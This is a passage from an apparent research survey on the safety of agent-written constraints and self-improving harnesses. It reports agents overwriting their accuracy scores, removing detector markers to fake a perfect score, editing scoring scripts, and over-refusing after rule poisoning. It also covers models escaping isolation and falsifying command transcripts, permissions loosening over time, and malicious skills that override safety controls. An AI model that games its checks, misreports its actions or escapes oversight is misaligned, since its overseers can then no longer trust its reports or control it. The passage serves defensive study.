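3. The synthesizer narrows a broad rule by adding an exception for requests that come from the user, and the gate tests it again. It gets two attempts.
4. The gate accepts a narrowed rule that passes and still detects the original attack. If neither attempt succeeds, it keeps the narrowest version that detects the attack.

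In ten poisoned runs, the gate checked 25 rules. Fifteen already accounted for the source of the request, nine became acceptable after narrowing, and one remained too broad. The gate still admitted that last rule, which prioritizes protection against the attack over legitimate work.

Both repairs restored much of the lost work. The table shows the share of legitimate membership tasks each agent completed. For gpt-oss-120b, it includes only the two tasks the model solves reliably without poisoning.

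| Condition | Nemotron | gpt-oss-120b |
|---|---|---|
| Poisoned, no repair | 52% | 44% |
| Matched benign example | 82% | 72% |
| Breadth test | 88% | 60% |
| Not poisoned | 100% | 100% |

Injections failed in all 60 attempts under each condition for both models. The breadth test did better than the matched example by only three tasks out of 50 with Nemotron, and the order was reversed with gpt-oss-120b, so there is no good evidence that either repair is better overall. The main advantage of the breadth test is that nobody has to supply an example. It also covers more kinds of request. With Nemotron, the agent succeeded in adding several people at once in eight of ten runs after the breadth test, compared with three of ten with the single matched example.

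Neither repair brought success back to 100%, partly because the agent sometimes refused a legitimate request that resembled the attack even when the rule contained the right exception. Noor and Jiang suggest that this could explain the weaker result with gpt-oss-120b, but they did not test this. A gate that examines only the text of a rule will miss this problem. A better gate would run the agent on legitimate tasks with the new rule before admitting it.

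Older security research gives another reason for caution about the breadth test. Some network defences automatically generate signatures, which are patterns for recognising and blocking malicious traffic. *Allergy Attack Against Automatic Signature Generation* (Chung and Mok, 2006) showed that an attacker can manipulate such a system into blocking legitimate traffic. In later work, Chung and Mok described two more advanced attacks that can succeed even if each new signature is tested on a collection of normal traffic, when that traffic has certain common characteristics. The breadth test's eight generated requests are a much smaller sample than such a collection, and an attacker who knows how the gate generates them could target a legitimate action that they leave out.

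For either repair to work with executable constraints, the harness would also have to record where each instruction came from and pass that information to the checker. SED's agent sees the whole conversation when it applies a narrowed rule, so it can tell whether the user or a web page asked for the change, but a checker that receives only the tool call can't. If the checker had this information, the code would at least apply the exception the same way every time.

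### Whether false refusals are a security harm

Security engineers traditionally protect availability as well as secrecy and integrity, so they count an attack that stops legitimate work as a security problem. *LLM Safeguard is a Double-Edged Sword* (2024) described such attacks on language models, which trigger false alarms in a model's safeguards to block a legitimate user's requests. Choi and colleagues call over-refusal "the mirrored harm" and report it alongside every attack success rate.

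A false refusal is usually easier to repair than a false permit, because the user can add the colleague by hand, but nobody can recall a confidential document once an outsider has read it. This is a good reason to consider most false refusals less serious, but not to ignore them. In Noor and Jiang's attack, the attacker chooses which kind of work to block, needs only one successful message and leaves behind a rule that persists. This could have serious consequences if the blocked action is urgent. For example, a rule against all membership changes might stop an agent from removing an intruder from a channel, though Noor and Jiang tested only additions and invitations.

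False refusals might also lead people to switch the constraint off. None of these experiments measured that pressure, so the risk is an inference. In Noor and Jiang's results, the agent with no learned rules completed every legitimate task, but the injection succeeded on all six tasks that carried it. A manager who disabled SED because staff could no longer add colleagues to channels would therefore end the refusals but restore the original vulnerability. An attacker could cause false refusals to get the constraint switched off, without having to make the rules more permissive.

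A less drastic response is to narrow or delete the one rule causing the problem. Both SED and Membrane store their lessons in readable text, so an administrator could do this without disabling the rest. The administrator would first have to find out which rule caused the refusal, and the agent's reply to the user may not identify it. A harness could make this much easier by logging which rules it retrieved for each refused task.

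## When a correct constraint meets a different environment

A constraint can fail because its assumptions are out of date, even if there is no attacker and its author made no mistake. Only some of the evidence on this problem concerns constraints that agents wrote. The rest comes from reusable tools, developers' accounts of their own harnesses, and two well-known accidents with code that people wrote.

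### Ten mines

In Minesweeper, the player uncovers the cells of a grid and tries to avoid the mines. Each uncovered safe cell shows how many of its neighbours contain mines. The Minesweeper code that Lou and colleagues published in *AutoHarness* first looks for cells that these numbers prove safe. If it finds none, it estimates the risk of each remaining cell and picks the one with the lowest risk.

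For a cell beside a revealed number, the estimate comes from the numbers nearby. For any other cell, the code uses an average for the whole board:

estimated risk = max(0, 10 − mines already identified) / unknown cells

The 10 is fixed. A code comment describes it as the number of mines on a standard eight-by-eight board and adds, "This is a common setup."

Suppose someone reuses this code on a larger board with 40 mines among 200 unknown cells. Before it has identified any mines, the code estimates the risk at 10/200, or 5%, when the true figure is 40/200, or 20%. This error can change which cell the program chooses. If a revealed 1 has eight unknown neighbours, each has a 12.5% risk, but the code would choose a cell elsewhere that it wrongly rates at 5%. Once it had identified ten mines, it would rate every cell away from the numbers as safe, even though 30 mines were still hidden.

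The code reads the board's height and width from the text, so it would run on the larger board without an error. Someone who saw it adapt to the new size might well assume it had also adapted to the number of mines.

This is not a defect in *AutoHarness*, because Lou and colleagues trained a separate harness for each of four Minesweeper variants. The line also affects only which legal cell the program guesses, so a wrong count would make the program lose games but would not cause a false permit or a false refusal.

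In the published chess code, the function that reads square names accepts only a1 to h8. This is correct for ordinary chess, but on a ten-by-ten board, a checker that used the function would presumably reject legal moves to squares outside that range.

### From test runs to matches

A checker's inputs can change even when the rules of the game stay the same. The learned code made only legal moves in its test runs, but in matches the action verifier's legal-move rate was below 100% in seven of the 16 one-player games. The rate was 96.59% in FifteenPuzzle, 97.24% in RushHour, 98.25% in PegJump, 98.48% in Sokoban, and above 99.7% in the other three. The harness still helped a great deal in some of these games, such as PegJump, where the same model without it made legal moves only 67.97% of the time.

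The gap probably arose because the moves came from a different source. During training, the code proposed its own moves, and the system corrected it when one was illegal. In matches, the language model proposed the moves, and it may have made kinds of mistakes that the checker never had to catch in training. The policies written entirely in code, which also chose their own moves in matches, made only legal moves in all 16 games. Lou and colleagues do not explain the gap. A limit on retries could also produce it if the harness eventually had to play a move that the checker had rejected.

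The 3.41% rate of illegal moves in FifteenPuzzle is more than 100 times 3 in 10,000, the lowest upper bound the clean tests could support. The two figures are compatible because the bound covers only moves produced in the same way as the tested ones. A team that uses an old checker with a new model also changes the checker's inputs, even if its tools and data stay the same.

### Four kinds of change

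A change in the environment, a tool's interface, the permissions and data at stake, or the model can make an assumption stale. The table gives an invented example of each.

| What changes | The constraint | What goes wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Environment | Block writes to the folder that holds customer records | The company moves the records to another folder, which the guard leaves open |
| Tool interface | Allow an email if the address in the `to` field is inside the company | A new version of the tool adds a `bcc` field, which the checker does not read |
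| Permissions and data | Allow any query that only reads the database, because the customers in it are invented | Another team uses the checker on real patient records |
| Model | Allow any script under 20 lines without approval, because the model can do little harm in so few | A stronger model can do much more in 20 lines |

Testing the guard with the real tools could expose the first two problems. The third is harder to find because the checker does what it did before, and only someone who knows what the data means can tell that the rule is now wrong. To find the fourth, a tester would have to learn what the new model can do.

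All four examples are false permits, but the same kinds of change can also cause false refusals. If the email tool renamed its `to` field, for example, a checker that required an address there would refuse every message, and users would notice the same day. Developers can take advantage of this by making a checker refuse any call with a field it doesn't recognise. It would then refuse emails that use the new `bcc` field.

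### Moving a harness to another project or model

A transfer test measures how well a harness works outside the setting that produced it. Shah and Kathrotia (2026) ran one in *Harnesses That Improve Themselves*, with an agent that used Gemini 3.8 Flash to fix bugs in open-source Python projects. A stronger model revised the agent's harness one module at a time, using tasks from SymPy, and kept a revision only if it also passed a check on separate SymPy tasks. Shah and Kathrotia then froze the harness and tested it on 20 new SymPy tasks and 20 tasks from Django, a web framework.

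One accepted module is an executable constraint on when the agent may stop. It allows the agent to declare a task finished only if the agent has changed some code, the edited Python files compile, and a test run succeeds after the edit.

The frozen harness solved eight of 20 tasks in each project, while the original had solved two in SymPy and none in Django. The stop check also transferred to Django. Three of the 20 Django runs with the original harness ended with no change to the code or no test after the last edit, compared with none with the evolved harness. When the agent had only a written rule against stopping this way, six of the 20 runs still ended unverified.

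Shah and Kathrotia next gave the same harness to Gemini 4 Argon, a stronger model. It solved 15 of the 40 tasks, compared with 16 for Flash, but one Django run ended unverified. That run used an exception in the stop check that lets the agent finish on its last turn so that a late edit isn't lost. Flash ran with the same exception and had no unverified Django runs. The single case could easily be chance, since even zero cases in 20 runs is compatible with a true rate of up to about 14%.

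A limit on the number of turns did not carry over as well. In another condition, the optimizer rewrote the whole harness at once without such checks and raised the limit from 12 turns to 28. This version solved 17 of the 40 tasks with Flash but only 12 with Argon. Shah and Kathrotia attribute the drop to Argon's longer reasoning, which accumulated over 28 turns because the harness did not shorten old material.

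Both projects in this test are written in Python, and the stop check requires edited Python files to compile. A JavaScript project would have no such files, so the condition would always hold and broken code could pass that part of the check. Shah and Kathrotia did not test this, and they list adaptation to changing tools and software as an open problem. The constraint they tested improves the quality of work, and a permission check might transfer differently.

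More testing in the original setting doesn't solve this problem. Wei and colleagues derive a statistical guarantee that an accepted revision improves on the current harness, but the guarantee covers only the mix of tasks seen so far. They propose comparing three versions whenever the model changes: the unchanged harness, a harness transferred from another model, and one evolved again for the new model. The comparison would show which gains last and which need further work.

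### Tools reused on more sensitive tasks

Shao, Ren and colleagues (2025), in *Your Agent May Misevolve*, tested what happens when an agent writes a tool for a harmless task and then reuses it on a riskier one. They wrote 25 pairs of tasks, each based on a known type of security vulnerability. In one pair, the agent first had to unpack an archive, and could write and store a tool to do so. It then had to unpack a second archive, which might contain a file name designed to overwrite a system file outside the chosen folder.

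Across eight leading models of the time, the second task was unsafe in 65.5% of cases on average. The rate ranged from 56% for Gemini 2.5 Pro, which was also the judge, to 76% for GPT-4o. On average, the stored tool itself was vulnerable in 34.5% of cases. In another 31.0%, the tool was sound but the agent used it unsafely, usually by leaving out a check. Scanning stored tools for vulnerabilities would have missed nearly half of the failures.

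These rates don't show how much of the danger comes from reuse, because an agent that wrote a new tool for the second task might have made the same mistakes. The tools were also general-purpose code rather than constraints, although checking the file names in an archive is a small constraint.

The team's most relevant example is a tool for removing personal information, which decides what data may be passed on. An agent wrote it for customer records, with a fixed list of items to remove, such as names and phone numbers. The agent later reused the tool on medical records, where it left in patients' ages and postal codes, which together can reveal who a patient is. The tool worked as the agent had intended, but its list was too short for the new data. The researchers wrote this case and four others by hand, so it shows that the failure can happen but not how often.

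Shao and colleagues suggest having a model recheck a stored tool's safety each time an agent reuses it, but they did not test this. They did test a simpler precaution on agents that consult memories of past work. These agents often repeated actions that had earned good ratings, such as offering refunds nobody had asked for, even when the actions now harmed the user or the company. Telling the agents to treat the memories as references rather than rules reduced the average share of unsafe responses from 71.8% to 51.4%. The test covered written experience, not code, and such an instruction would not help a checker that runs automatically.

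### Limits written for a weaker model

Anthropic's *Scaling Managed Agents* describes an assumption in the company's own harness that stopped being true when the model changed. Claude Sonnet 4.5 tended to finish tasks too early as it approached the limit of its context window, the amount of text it can take in at once, so the developers changed the harness to clear the context from time to time. When they ran the same harness with Claude Opus 4.5, that model did not finish early, and the resets had become "dead weight".

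Anthropic's *Agent Harness Design* (2026) advises developers to retest such assumptions whenever models improve markedly, and to remove what they no longer need. The same harness can produce very different results with different models. On BrowseComp, a web research test, one set-up for summarising past context gave 43% accuracy with Sonnet 4.5, 68% with Opus 4.5 and 84% with Opus 4.6. *Bridging intent and execution in agentic systems*, which comes from outside Anthropic, similarly reports that adjustments that improve results with one model often stop helping with newer ones, and that some make the results worse.

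These examples concern performance aids, which a stronger model may no longer need. A security limit, by contrast, may be enough for a weak model but too loose for a strong one.

Anthropic describes one such case involving access tokens, the credentials that let an agent use an outside service. In an earlier design, code written by Claude ran in the same container as the tokens, so a prompt injection only had to get Claude to read them. The developers moved the tokens out of the container, and a separate program now fetches them and makes the call, so the model never handles them. They could have given each token fewer permissions instead, but they thought this would rely on an assumption about what Claude could not do with a limited token, and that assumption becomes less safe as models improve. The new design depends much less on how capable the model is. Anthropic does not report any model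 misusing a limited token, so the change is a precaution, not evidence of an actual failure.

The advice to remove unneeded parts of a harness is therefore risky for constraints. A guard may have blocked nothing for months only because nobody attacked the system in that time. Anthropic itself recommends keeping special controls for some high-stakes actions and suggests asking the user to confirm actions that are hard to reverse.

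The same guide mentions a constraint that tests its own assumption. A file-editing tool can block an agent from overwriting a file that has changed since the agent last read it. The tool compares the two versions when the agent tries to write, so nobody has to predict what other people or programs will do to the file. Similarly, a checker could confirm that a tool's version and fields match those the checker was written for. This would catch many interface changes, but it would not detect that the data had become more sensitive or the model more capable.

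### Ariane 5

On 4 June 1996, Europe's Ariane 5 rocket veered off course and broke up less than a minute into its first flight. The Ariane 501 Inquiry Board, in *Ariane 5 Flight 501 Failure* (1996), traced the loss to software from the older Ariane 4, where it had worked without trouble.

The software belonged to the unit that measures the rocket's position and movement. One of its functions aligned the instruments before launch and kept running for about 40 seconds after lift-off. This was a side effect of a feature that let engineers on Ariane 4 quickly restart a countdown stopped in its last seconds. Ariane 5 had a different launch sequence and no use for the feature, but the project kept it so that the two rockets would share software.

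The function converted a value related to horizontal velocity into a 16-bit integer, which can't exceed 32,767. On Ariane 4, the value stayed safely below that limit. Ariane 5 built up horizontal velocity five times as fast, so the value grew too large and the conversion failed. The specification required the unit's processor to shut down after any such error. The backup unit, which ran the same software, had shut down for the same reason a fraction of a second earlier. The main computer then treated the failed unit's diagnostic output as flight data and swung the engine nozzles hard to one side.

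The engineers had found seven variables that might cause this type of error. They protected four and left the other three unprotected to limit the processor's workload, reasoning that these three had physical limits or a large margin of safety. The source code did not record that reasoning, and the Board found that the volume of documents had obscured it from outside reviewers. Someone who read only the code could have seen that a check was missing, but not why the engineers had thought this was acceptable.

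The tests did not expose the mistake either. The project partners had agreed to leave Ariane 5's trajectory out of the unit's specification, so nobody tested the unit under Ariane 5's flight conditions. Simulations of the whole flight used a software model in place of the unit. The Board concluded that a ground test with simulated flight data would have revealed the failure.

A provenance record would not have helped, because it would have correctly listed a known supplier and a series of successful flights. The second unit did not help either, because two identical programs fail together when the fault is in the design. The shutdown rule made sense for random hardware faults, where a healthy backup can take over.

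Among other changes, the Board recommended that engineers list every implicit assumption in the flight software and check it against the restrictions on the equipment. It also wanted the documents that justify a design to receive the same attention as the code.

The comparison with agents is limited. Unlike a checker, the failed function did not decide which actions were allowed, and several organisations had reviewed the design. An agent that copies a checker may find no record of why it was written that way. The engineers could have tested the software against a predicted trajectory, whereas a team often cannot list in advance the situations a checker will meet.

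### Knight Capital

Knight Capital, a US brokerage, lost more than $460 million from 45 minutes of mistaken trading on 1 August 2012. *In the Matter of Knight Capital Americas LLC* (2013), an order from the US securities regulator, the SEC, describes how a 2005 change had disabled a limit in old code that the firm no longer used.

Knight's routing software divided customers' orders into smaller ones and sent them to the market. One of its features, Power Peg, had a counter that stopped it when a customer's order was complete. Knight stopped using Power Peg in 2003 but left it on its servers. In 2005, Knight moved the counter to another part of the software without retesting Power Peg. If Power Peg had run after that, it would have kept sending orders even after the customer's order was complete.

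In 2012, Knight wrote new code to replace Power Peg and reused the setting that had once switched it on. A technician forgot to copy the new code to one of eight servers. When orders with that setting arrived there, they activated Power Peg, which kept sending orders to the market. The software made about four million trades from 212 customer orders. Staff then removed the new code from the other seven servers to fix the problem, but this made it worse because incoming orders still carried the setting and now activated Power Peg on those servers too.

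The counter was an ordinary constraint, and it failed because someone changed the software around it. The attempted repair shows that replacing a faulty checker with an earlier version can also be unsafe. Even if the old code was safe when it last ran, the settings and tools around it may have changed since. Shah and Kathrotia warn of a related problem in systems that archive old harnesses. If a company tightens its permission rules, an older harness keeps the score it earned under the looser ones, so the system may keep using an unsafe version unless someone tests it again.

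The account where the unwanted trades accumulated had a $2 million limit, but Knight had not connected this limit to any control that could block orders. Before the market opened, Knight's systems sent staff 97 emails that mentioned an error with Power Peg. Knight had not designed these messages as alerts, and staff generally did not read them. According to the SEC, a second person checking the installation could have noticed the missed server, and a test in 2005 could have revealed the disabled counter.

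Knight settled without admitting or denying the SEC's findings. The case differs from code reuse between agents in that people wrote the software, it stayed within one firm, and the loss also required a mistake during installation. But the firm did not use Power Peg for nine years, so the missing limit could not cause a visible failure. A guard against a rare action could stay in an agent's library for just as long before anyone found out that it no longer worked.

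## Audits of agents that rewrite their own harness

At Knight Capital, people disabled a limit by changing the software around it. An agent that revises its own harness changes the surrounding code in every round, and it can also change the code that scores it, logs its actions or limits what it may do. In *Auditing Harness Tampering in Self-Improving Agents*, Wang, Zhang and Shao (2026) searched the published runs of five AI systems for edits that corrupt this code. Their evidence covers all kinds of executable harness code, not only constraints.

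### What counts as tampering

Harness tampering is an edit that raises a measured score, or breaks a condition the harness is supposed to maintain, without making the agent better at its tasks. In the paper's main example, most of a large change is harmless, but two lines replace the agent's overall accuracy with 1.0 just before the harness saves it to a file. The agent solves no more tasks, but anything that later reads the file will treat the agent's score as perfect.

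Wang and colleagues classify each case in two ways. One is by the function of the harness in which the fault occurs:

- *Execution* configures and runs a version of the agent.
- *Evaluation* turns the results into scores or judgments.
- *Selection* decides which versions to keep.
- *Recording* stores versions, results and decisions.
- *Propagation* supplies versions, records, memory or context to later rounds.

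The other is by the obligation the edit violates. The table lists the seven obligations, with an invented violation of each for a harness with a payment checker.

| Obligation | What must hold | Example of a violation |
|---|---|---|
| Measurement validity | A measurement supports the conclusion drawn from it | The harness tests the checker only on payments that it should allow |
| Representational fidelity | A record matches what happened | The log shows a failed test as passed |
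| Procedural integrity | A decision follows the required procedure | The harness skips the second review of a new checker |
| Authorization and access | An action stays within its permitted boundary | The agent gives itself write access to the payment records |
| Protected artifacts and state | A protected object keeps its required contents | The agent edits the list of blocked accounts |
| Provenance | An item is linked to its true author, source and version | A checker written by an agent carries an engineer's name |
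| Completeness | Every required item is present | The test suite no longer includes foreign payments |

Overwriting the accuracy is a failure of representational fidelity in recording. Faults in propagation are especially serious for inherited constraints because they affect every later version. If an edit gives each new version last year's checker labeled with the current version number, it also violates provenance, and an operator who later searches for copies of the old checker will not find them. Authorization violations matter because they widen what the agent can do, including what it can edit next.

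The classification depends only on how the edit changed the code, not on the agent's intentions or whether the edit improved its score, so an accidental bug in a logging routine can count as tampering.

One case in *Darwin Gödel Machine* (2025), which introduced the system, is harder to explain as a bug. The underlying model sometimes wrote text that looked like the output of a tool it had never run, including reports of passed tests. The researchers asked the system to fix this. They had added special markers to genuine tool use, and their detector treated the same markers in the model's ordinary text as signs of imitation. One version of the agent got a perfect score by removing the markers, so the detector found nothing. Sakana AI, which helped develop the system, notes in *The Darwin Gödel Machine* that the instructions had explicitly forbidden this. The researchers caught it because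 the system keeps a history of every change. They had hidden the detector's code from the agent, and found that this kind of gaming was more common when the code was visible.

### How well language models detect it

Nobody had labelled the edits in real runs as good or bad, so Wang and colleagues planted some. They took recorded changes from AFlow, the Darwin Gödel Machine and Hyperagents, and had GPT-5.6 Sol insert one to five pairs of edits into each. The two edits in a pair belong at the same place and seem to serve the same purpose, but only one violates an obligation. Because GPT-5.6 Sol wrote both, an auditor can't identify tampering just by recognising the model's writing style.

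The auditors did two tasks. In classification, they were shown the lines to judge. In localization, they had to find the tampered lines in the whole change, as they would in practice. The table shows some of the results.

| Auditor | Classification accuracy | Tampered edits found | Benign edits wrongly flagged | Cost of localization test |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 90.4% | 84.2% | 9.4% | $168.90 |
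| GPT-5.6 Luna | 89.6% | 74.9% | 6.3% | $7.90 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 87.6% | 86.7% | 9.3% | $244.00 |
| Gemini 3.7 Flash | 56.0% | 24.8% | 0.2% | $14.70 |
| Qwen 3.5 9B, fine-tuned | 53.5% | 83.4% | 81.2% | $3.50 |

Claude Opus 5 classified edits most accurately, at a cost of $96.80. Luna cost $2.90 and was less than a percentage point behind, but it missed a quarter of the tampered edits when it had to find them itself. The fine-tuned Qwen model found more because it flagged almost everything.

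Auditors were much worse at identifying the type of tampering. In the localization test, Luna named the right function for 40.2% of the tampered edits and the right obligation for 46.0%. Those figures count missed edits as errors, but Luna named the right function for only a little more than half of the edits it found.

### Findings in published runs

Wang and colleagues chose Luna for the real audit for its low cost, and ran it once on each iteration of the systems' main runs. ADAS and AFlow search for better agent designs and workflows, which they write as code. The Darwin Gödel Machine and Hyperagents revise the code of their own agents. ScientistOne, an automated research system, does not evolve its harness, but its agents can edit their workspace and shared settings.

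| System | Iterations with a finding | Findings per iteration | Findings inherited by the final best agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| ADAS | 84.6% | 1.12 | Unknown |
| Hyperagents | 73.6% | 0.94 | 5.2 |
| Darwin Gödel Machine | 63.1% | 1.18 | 3.5 |
| ScientistOne | 29.6% | 0.31 | 1.0 |
| AFlow | 18.3% | 0.18 | 0.3 |

For the last column, the team traced the ancestors of the best agent in each run, counted the findings still present in its line, and averaged over runs. ADAS's published files do not contain enough information for this. In Hyperagents and the Darwin Gödel Machine, some edits from the first ten iterations remained at the end of runs of 80 to 100 iterations. Shorter runs accumulated few findings, and several of AFlow's final agents had none.

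This persistence is consistent with Roesner and Kohno's experiments, in which insecure habits survived further evolution on clean tasks. But it doesn't show that selection favoured the flagged edits. At Hyperagents' overall rate of 0.94 findings per iteration, a line of five or six ancestors would collect about 5.2 findings even if they had no effect on selection. For the Darwin Gödel Machine, three ancestors would be enough.

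The types of findings also differed between systems. Evaluation code accounted for 59% of the findings in Hyperagents, and execution code accounted for 42% in ADAS. Provenance violations made up 48% of the findings in AFlow, but this was only about ten cases. Luna often misidentifies the function or obligation, so these breakdowns are weaker evidence than the totals.

### How many findings are real

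The share of Luna's flags that are correct depends heavily on how common tampering is. If 10 of every 1,000 edits were tampered with, Luna would flag about 7.5 of them, along with about 62 (6.3%) of the 990 good edits. Only about one in nine flags would be correct. That share would rise to half if about 8% of edits were tampered with, and to 92% if half of them were.

The published rates cannot be corrected with these figures, because they count iterations and the error rates apply to single edits. If each iteration were a single edit, Luna would flag at most 74.9% of them even if every one were tampered, yet it flagged 84.6% in ADAS. An iteration usually contains several edits, and each is another chance for a false alarm. If *n* harmless edits each have a 6.3% chance of being flagged, independently of one another, the chance of at least one flag is

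1 − (1 − 0.063)ⁿ

The chance of a false alarm is 18% with three edits, about the rate for AFlow, and 73% with 20 edits, about the rate for Hyperagents. False alarms alone could therefore produce rates like those in the audit, and systems that make larger changes would look worse.

This calculation probably overstates the problem, because the harmless edits in the test were designed to resemble tampering and most ordinary edits should be easier for Luna to clear. But the test counted a false alarm only when it fell on one of the planted harmless edits, so the 6.3% excludes any good code Luna may have flagged elsewhere in the same change. Luna's missed detections, by contrast, make the published rates too low.

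The ADAS rate, which is the highest, is also more uncertain because Luna's accuracy was tested only on edits planted in the other three self-improving systems. The test did not cover ScientistOne either. Wang and colleagues also inspected a sample of Luna's real findings by hand, but the main paper gives no figure for how many were right.

An audit finding can be correct even if the agent did not inflate its score. Zhang, Zhao and colleagues (2026) kept the official evaluation procedure and the method of choosing parents fixed in the main experiments of *Hyperagents*. The agent could rewrite the code it used to assess or track its work, but not the procedure that produced the score used to select it. The gains on paper review and robotics also carried over to held-out test tasks, which would be unlikely if the gains came only from false scores.

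The developers of the Darwin Gödel Machine reviewed their system's changes and reported no harmful or malicious behaviour, while Luna found tampering in 63.1% of iterations. These results are compatible because Luna's audit used a much wider definition. It would count a missing log entry, which a reviewer probably wouldn't consider malicious. The audit is good evidence that these systems often edit sensitive parts of their harness and that nobody should assume the edits are sound, but it does not establish how often agents cheat.

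### Gradual loosening of permissions

An audit of one change at a time can also miss harm that builds up over several changes. In *Towards Portable Specification of the Agent Harness*, Gertler, Novelli and Floridi (2026) give a hypothetical example in which an agent changes a test so that it accepts incomplete output, then gives a new tool write access, and finally disables the approval that the tool required. Each edit might look like a minor repair, but together they leave a tool that can change data without approval and a test that is less likely to detect the damage. Gertler and colleagues call this "progressive envelope degradation", where the envelope is the set of limits around the agent. They do not measure how often it occurs.

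Luna compared each change with the version immediately before it. Such a review may approve every change because each one is small. For example, if a rule lets each new version raise a spending limit by up to 10%, the limit can grow more than tenfold in 25 versions. Comparing each version with a fixed, approved baseline would reveal the total change.

Shah and Kathrotia propose a stricter rule for permissions, under which a modified harness may never give itself broader access to files, networks or other programs than its parent had. If *P*ₖ is the set of permissions in version *k*, the rule requires

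*P*₀ ⊇ *P*₁ ⊇ *P*₂ ⊇ … ⊇ *P*ₖ

No version can then exceed the original's permissions, however many edits separate them. When an agent needs more access, someone outside the harness has to grant it. Wei and colleagues state the principle as "creating capabilities must not confer authority." For example, an agent may write a tool for deleting records without gaining permission to delete any. They consider it an open problem how to revoke a grant when the software it depends on changes.

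The rule would stop the second edit in Gertler and colleagues' sequence. It would not stop the first, which weakens a test but adds no permissions. It would stop the third only if the operator counts acting without approval as a permission. Gertler and colleagues recommend describing approval rules separately from the sandbox for a similar reason. Even when the sandbox is intact, an agent can destroy files that it is allowed to reach but should have asked about first.

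Loosening can also happen by accident. Some systems that optimise a harness keep it small by deleting code that never runs, which could include a guard against a rare action. Shah and Kathrotia mention fault-injection tests, which deliberately create errors, as a way to protect rarely used recovery code. Such tests should also protect a guard if they attempt the action it forbids.

*Multi-Task Self-Evolving Harnesses with the Agent as Its Own Optimizer* (Xu, 2026) reports a case of gradual damage, though not to permissions. GPT-5.6 Luna, this time revising its own harness, added a function that deleted old parts of a conversation when it grew too long. Over the next three rounds, the model cut the amount kept from 480,000 characters to 48,000. The agent was taking longer because it had lost information it needed, but the model attributed the delay to repeated useless attempts and deleted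 still more. In some tasks, the deleted text included the user's requests. The final harness scored 9.23 percentage points below the simple one the model started with. A limit that exists only in the conversation, such as a request not to email anyone, could disappear in the same way.

Gertler and colleagues propose recording every significant change to the harness during a run, including the old and new settings, who requested the change and who authorised it, so that gradual changes are visible. The agent must not be able to edit past entries. Even then, the record may omit or misdescribe a change, so they recommend regularly comparing it with the settings in force.

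In July 2026, during internal cybersecurity evaluations at OpenAI, models bypassed their isolation and compromised parts of the company's research infrastructure and some outside systems. An independent investigation found that agents had shared techniques for making the recorded commands differ from those they ran. About 7% of the transcripts it examined contained such falsifications, all small in scale. Agents also tried to alter earlier transcript entries, but the investigation did not establish that any attempt succeeded. Protecting old entries would not have prevented the falsifications, because the false entries were wrong when they were first recorded.

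### Keeping safeguards out of the agent's reach

Shah and Kathrotia conclude that an editable harness must never control its own permissions, grading or audit logs. These belong in a separate part of the system that the agent cannot write to.

*RewardHackingAgents* (Atinafu and Cohen, 2026) measured the effect of moving the scoring script out of the agent's working folder. The agents trained small machine-learning models in a folder that also contained the script. They were not told to cheat, but they changed the script in about half the runs. When the researchers computed the score with a clean copy stored elsewhere, none of these changes affected the score. This protection increased the median running time by 25% to 31%. The agents used TinyLlama and Qwen1.5-7B, both very weak by current standards, so the rate of attempts is weak evidence about today's agents. The protection depends much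 less on the model, provided the agent cannot escape the folder.

In a separate test, agents ran scripted attacks that tampered with the scoring code or trained on the test data. Protecting the code and blocking access to the data each stopped only one of these attacks, so both measures were needed. Securing a constraint likewise requires protecting the data it uses. If a checker is stored safely but reads its spending limit from a file that the agent can edit, the agent can still change the limit.

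Self-improving systems differ in how much of the harness can be changed. *Self-Harness* (2026) allows edits only to the parts that the developers have marked as editable, and keeps the evaluator fixed. Xu lets the agent rewrite all of its harness, but puts the safeguards in a separate layer that runs the commands, isolates the agent and restricts its network access. He recommends the same separation for real deployments, along with a review of the evolved code before use.

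*Infinity Machine* (2026) describes a research agent with a similar protected layer, called the kernel. The agent's container never holds the grading code or any credentials, so the agent cannot read or change them. If an edit improves the score by a suspiciously large amount, the kernel holds it for review. The agent may propose a new evaluator, but outside the system's autonomous mode, a person must approve it before it takes effect.

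A strict separation seems to rule out constraint code that an agent writes for itself, as in *AutoHarness*. One way to allow it is to keep a fixed outer constraint and let the agent add a second one inside. If C₀ is the outer constraint and C₁ is the agent's, the harness performs an action only if both return 1:

C(*s*, *a*) = C₀(*s*, *a*) × C₁(*s*, *a*)

C₁ cannot permit anything that C₀ forbids, even if the agent writes C₁ badly. It can still miss a harmful action that C₀ allows, and it can refuse legitimate ones. This arrangement also requires that C₁ cannot act by itself, since its code could otherwise take harmful actions that C₀ never checks.

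The outer layer can also be wrong. In *Infinity Machine*, the operator wrote the verifiers, and agents could exploit two of them for a full iteration before anyone fixed them. An outer layer also doesn't prevent honest mistakes inside the harness. In Xu's experiment, GPT-5.6 Sol's last update added a rule that made one category of tasks impossible to complete, and the score on the benchmark containing those tasks fell from 47 to 38. The protected outer layer accepted the rule because it checked only that the edit stayed within the harness, kept to the size limit and still ran.

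## Attacks on shared code in public registries

The agents in these audits weakened their own harnesses, but a harness can also acquire a flaw when someone installs code from a public registry. Criminals were publishing malicious skills within three months of the first skill registries opening.

The best-documented attacks stole credentials or took over machines, and none planted a flaw in a checker for other agents to reuse. Attacks of that kind may have gone unnoticed, because surveys of the registries were not designed to find them. Liu, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Do Not Mention This to the User*, ran suspicious skills and looked for those that sent out fake credentials, contacted undocumented servers, unpacked hidden code or gained extra privileges. A checker that wrongly approves a payment does none of these things. Attackers probably also have less reason to target checkers than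 to steal passwords they can use immediately, because a flawed checker helps them only if an agent attempts the forbidden action.

Some attacks have targeted the instructions and settings that limit what agents do. Of the 157 malicious skills that Liu and colleagues confirmed, 24 contained instructions meant to override an agent's safety controls. Pillar Security describes a campaign in which an attacker's agent, hackerbot-claw, targeted popular repositories on GitHub. One repository used Claude Code to review proposed changes, and the attacker replaced the file of project instructions that Claude Code reads. Claude Code detected the injection and refused it within 82 seconds. Later in the campaign, the attacker published a code editor extension that bypassed the limits on several companies' coding agents by starting them in their most permissive mode, then prompted them to collect login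 keys.

An attack on constraint code through a registry is also technically possible. Some harnesses run small programs called hooks at fixed points, such as before a tool call, and these hooks can allow or block the call. Plug-ins, which are installable bundles of skills, commands and scripts, can include hooks. Red Hat (2026) cites a public demonstration in which the security firm PromptArmor attacked Claude Code with a malicious hook.

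The incidents below show how outsiders put harmful code where agents find it and which precautions fail, but they can't show how often attackers target constraints.

### What the registries hold

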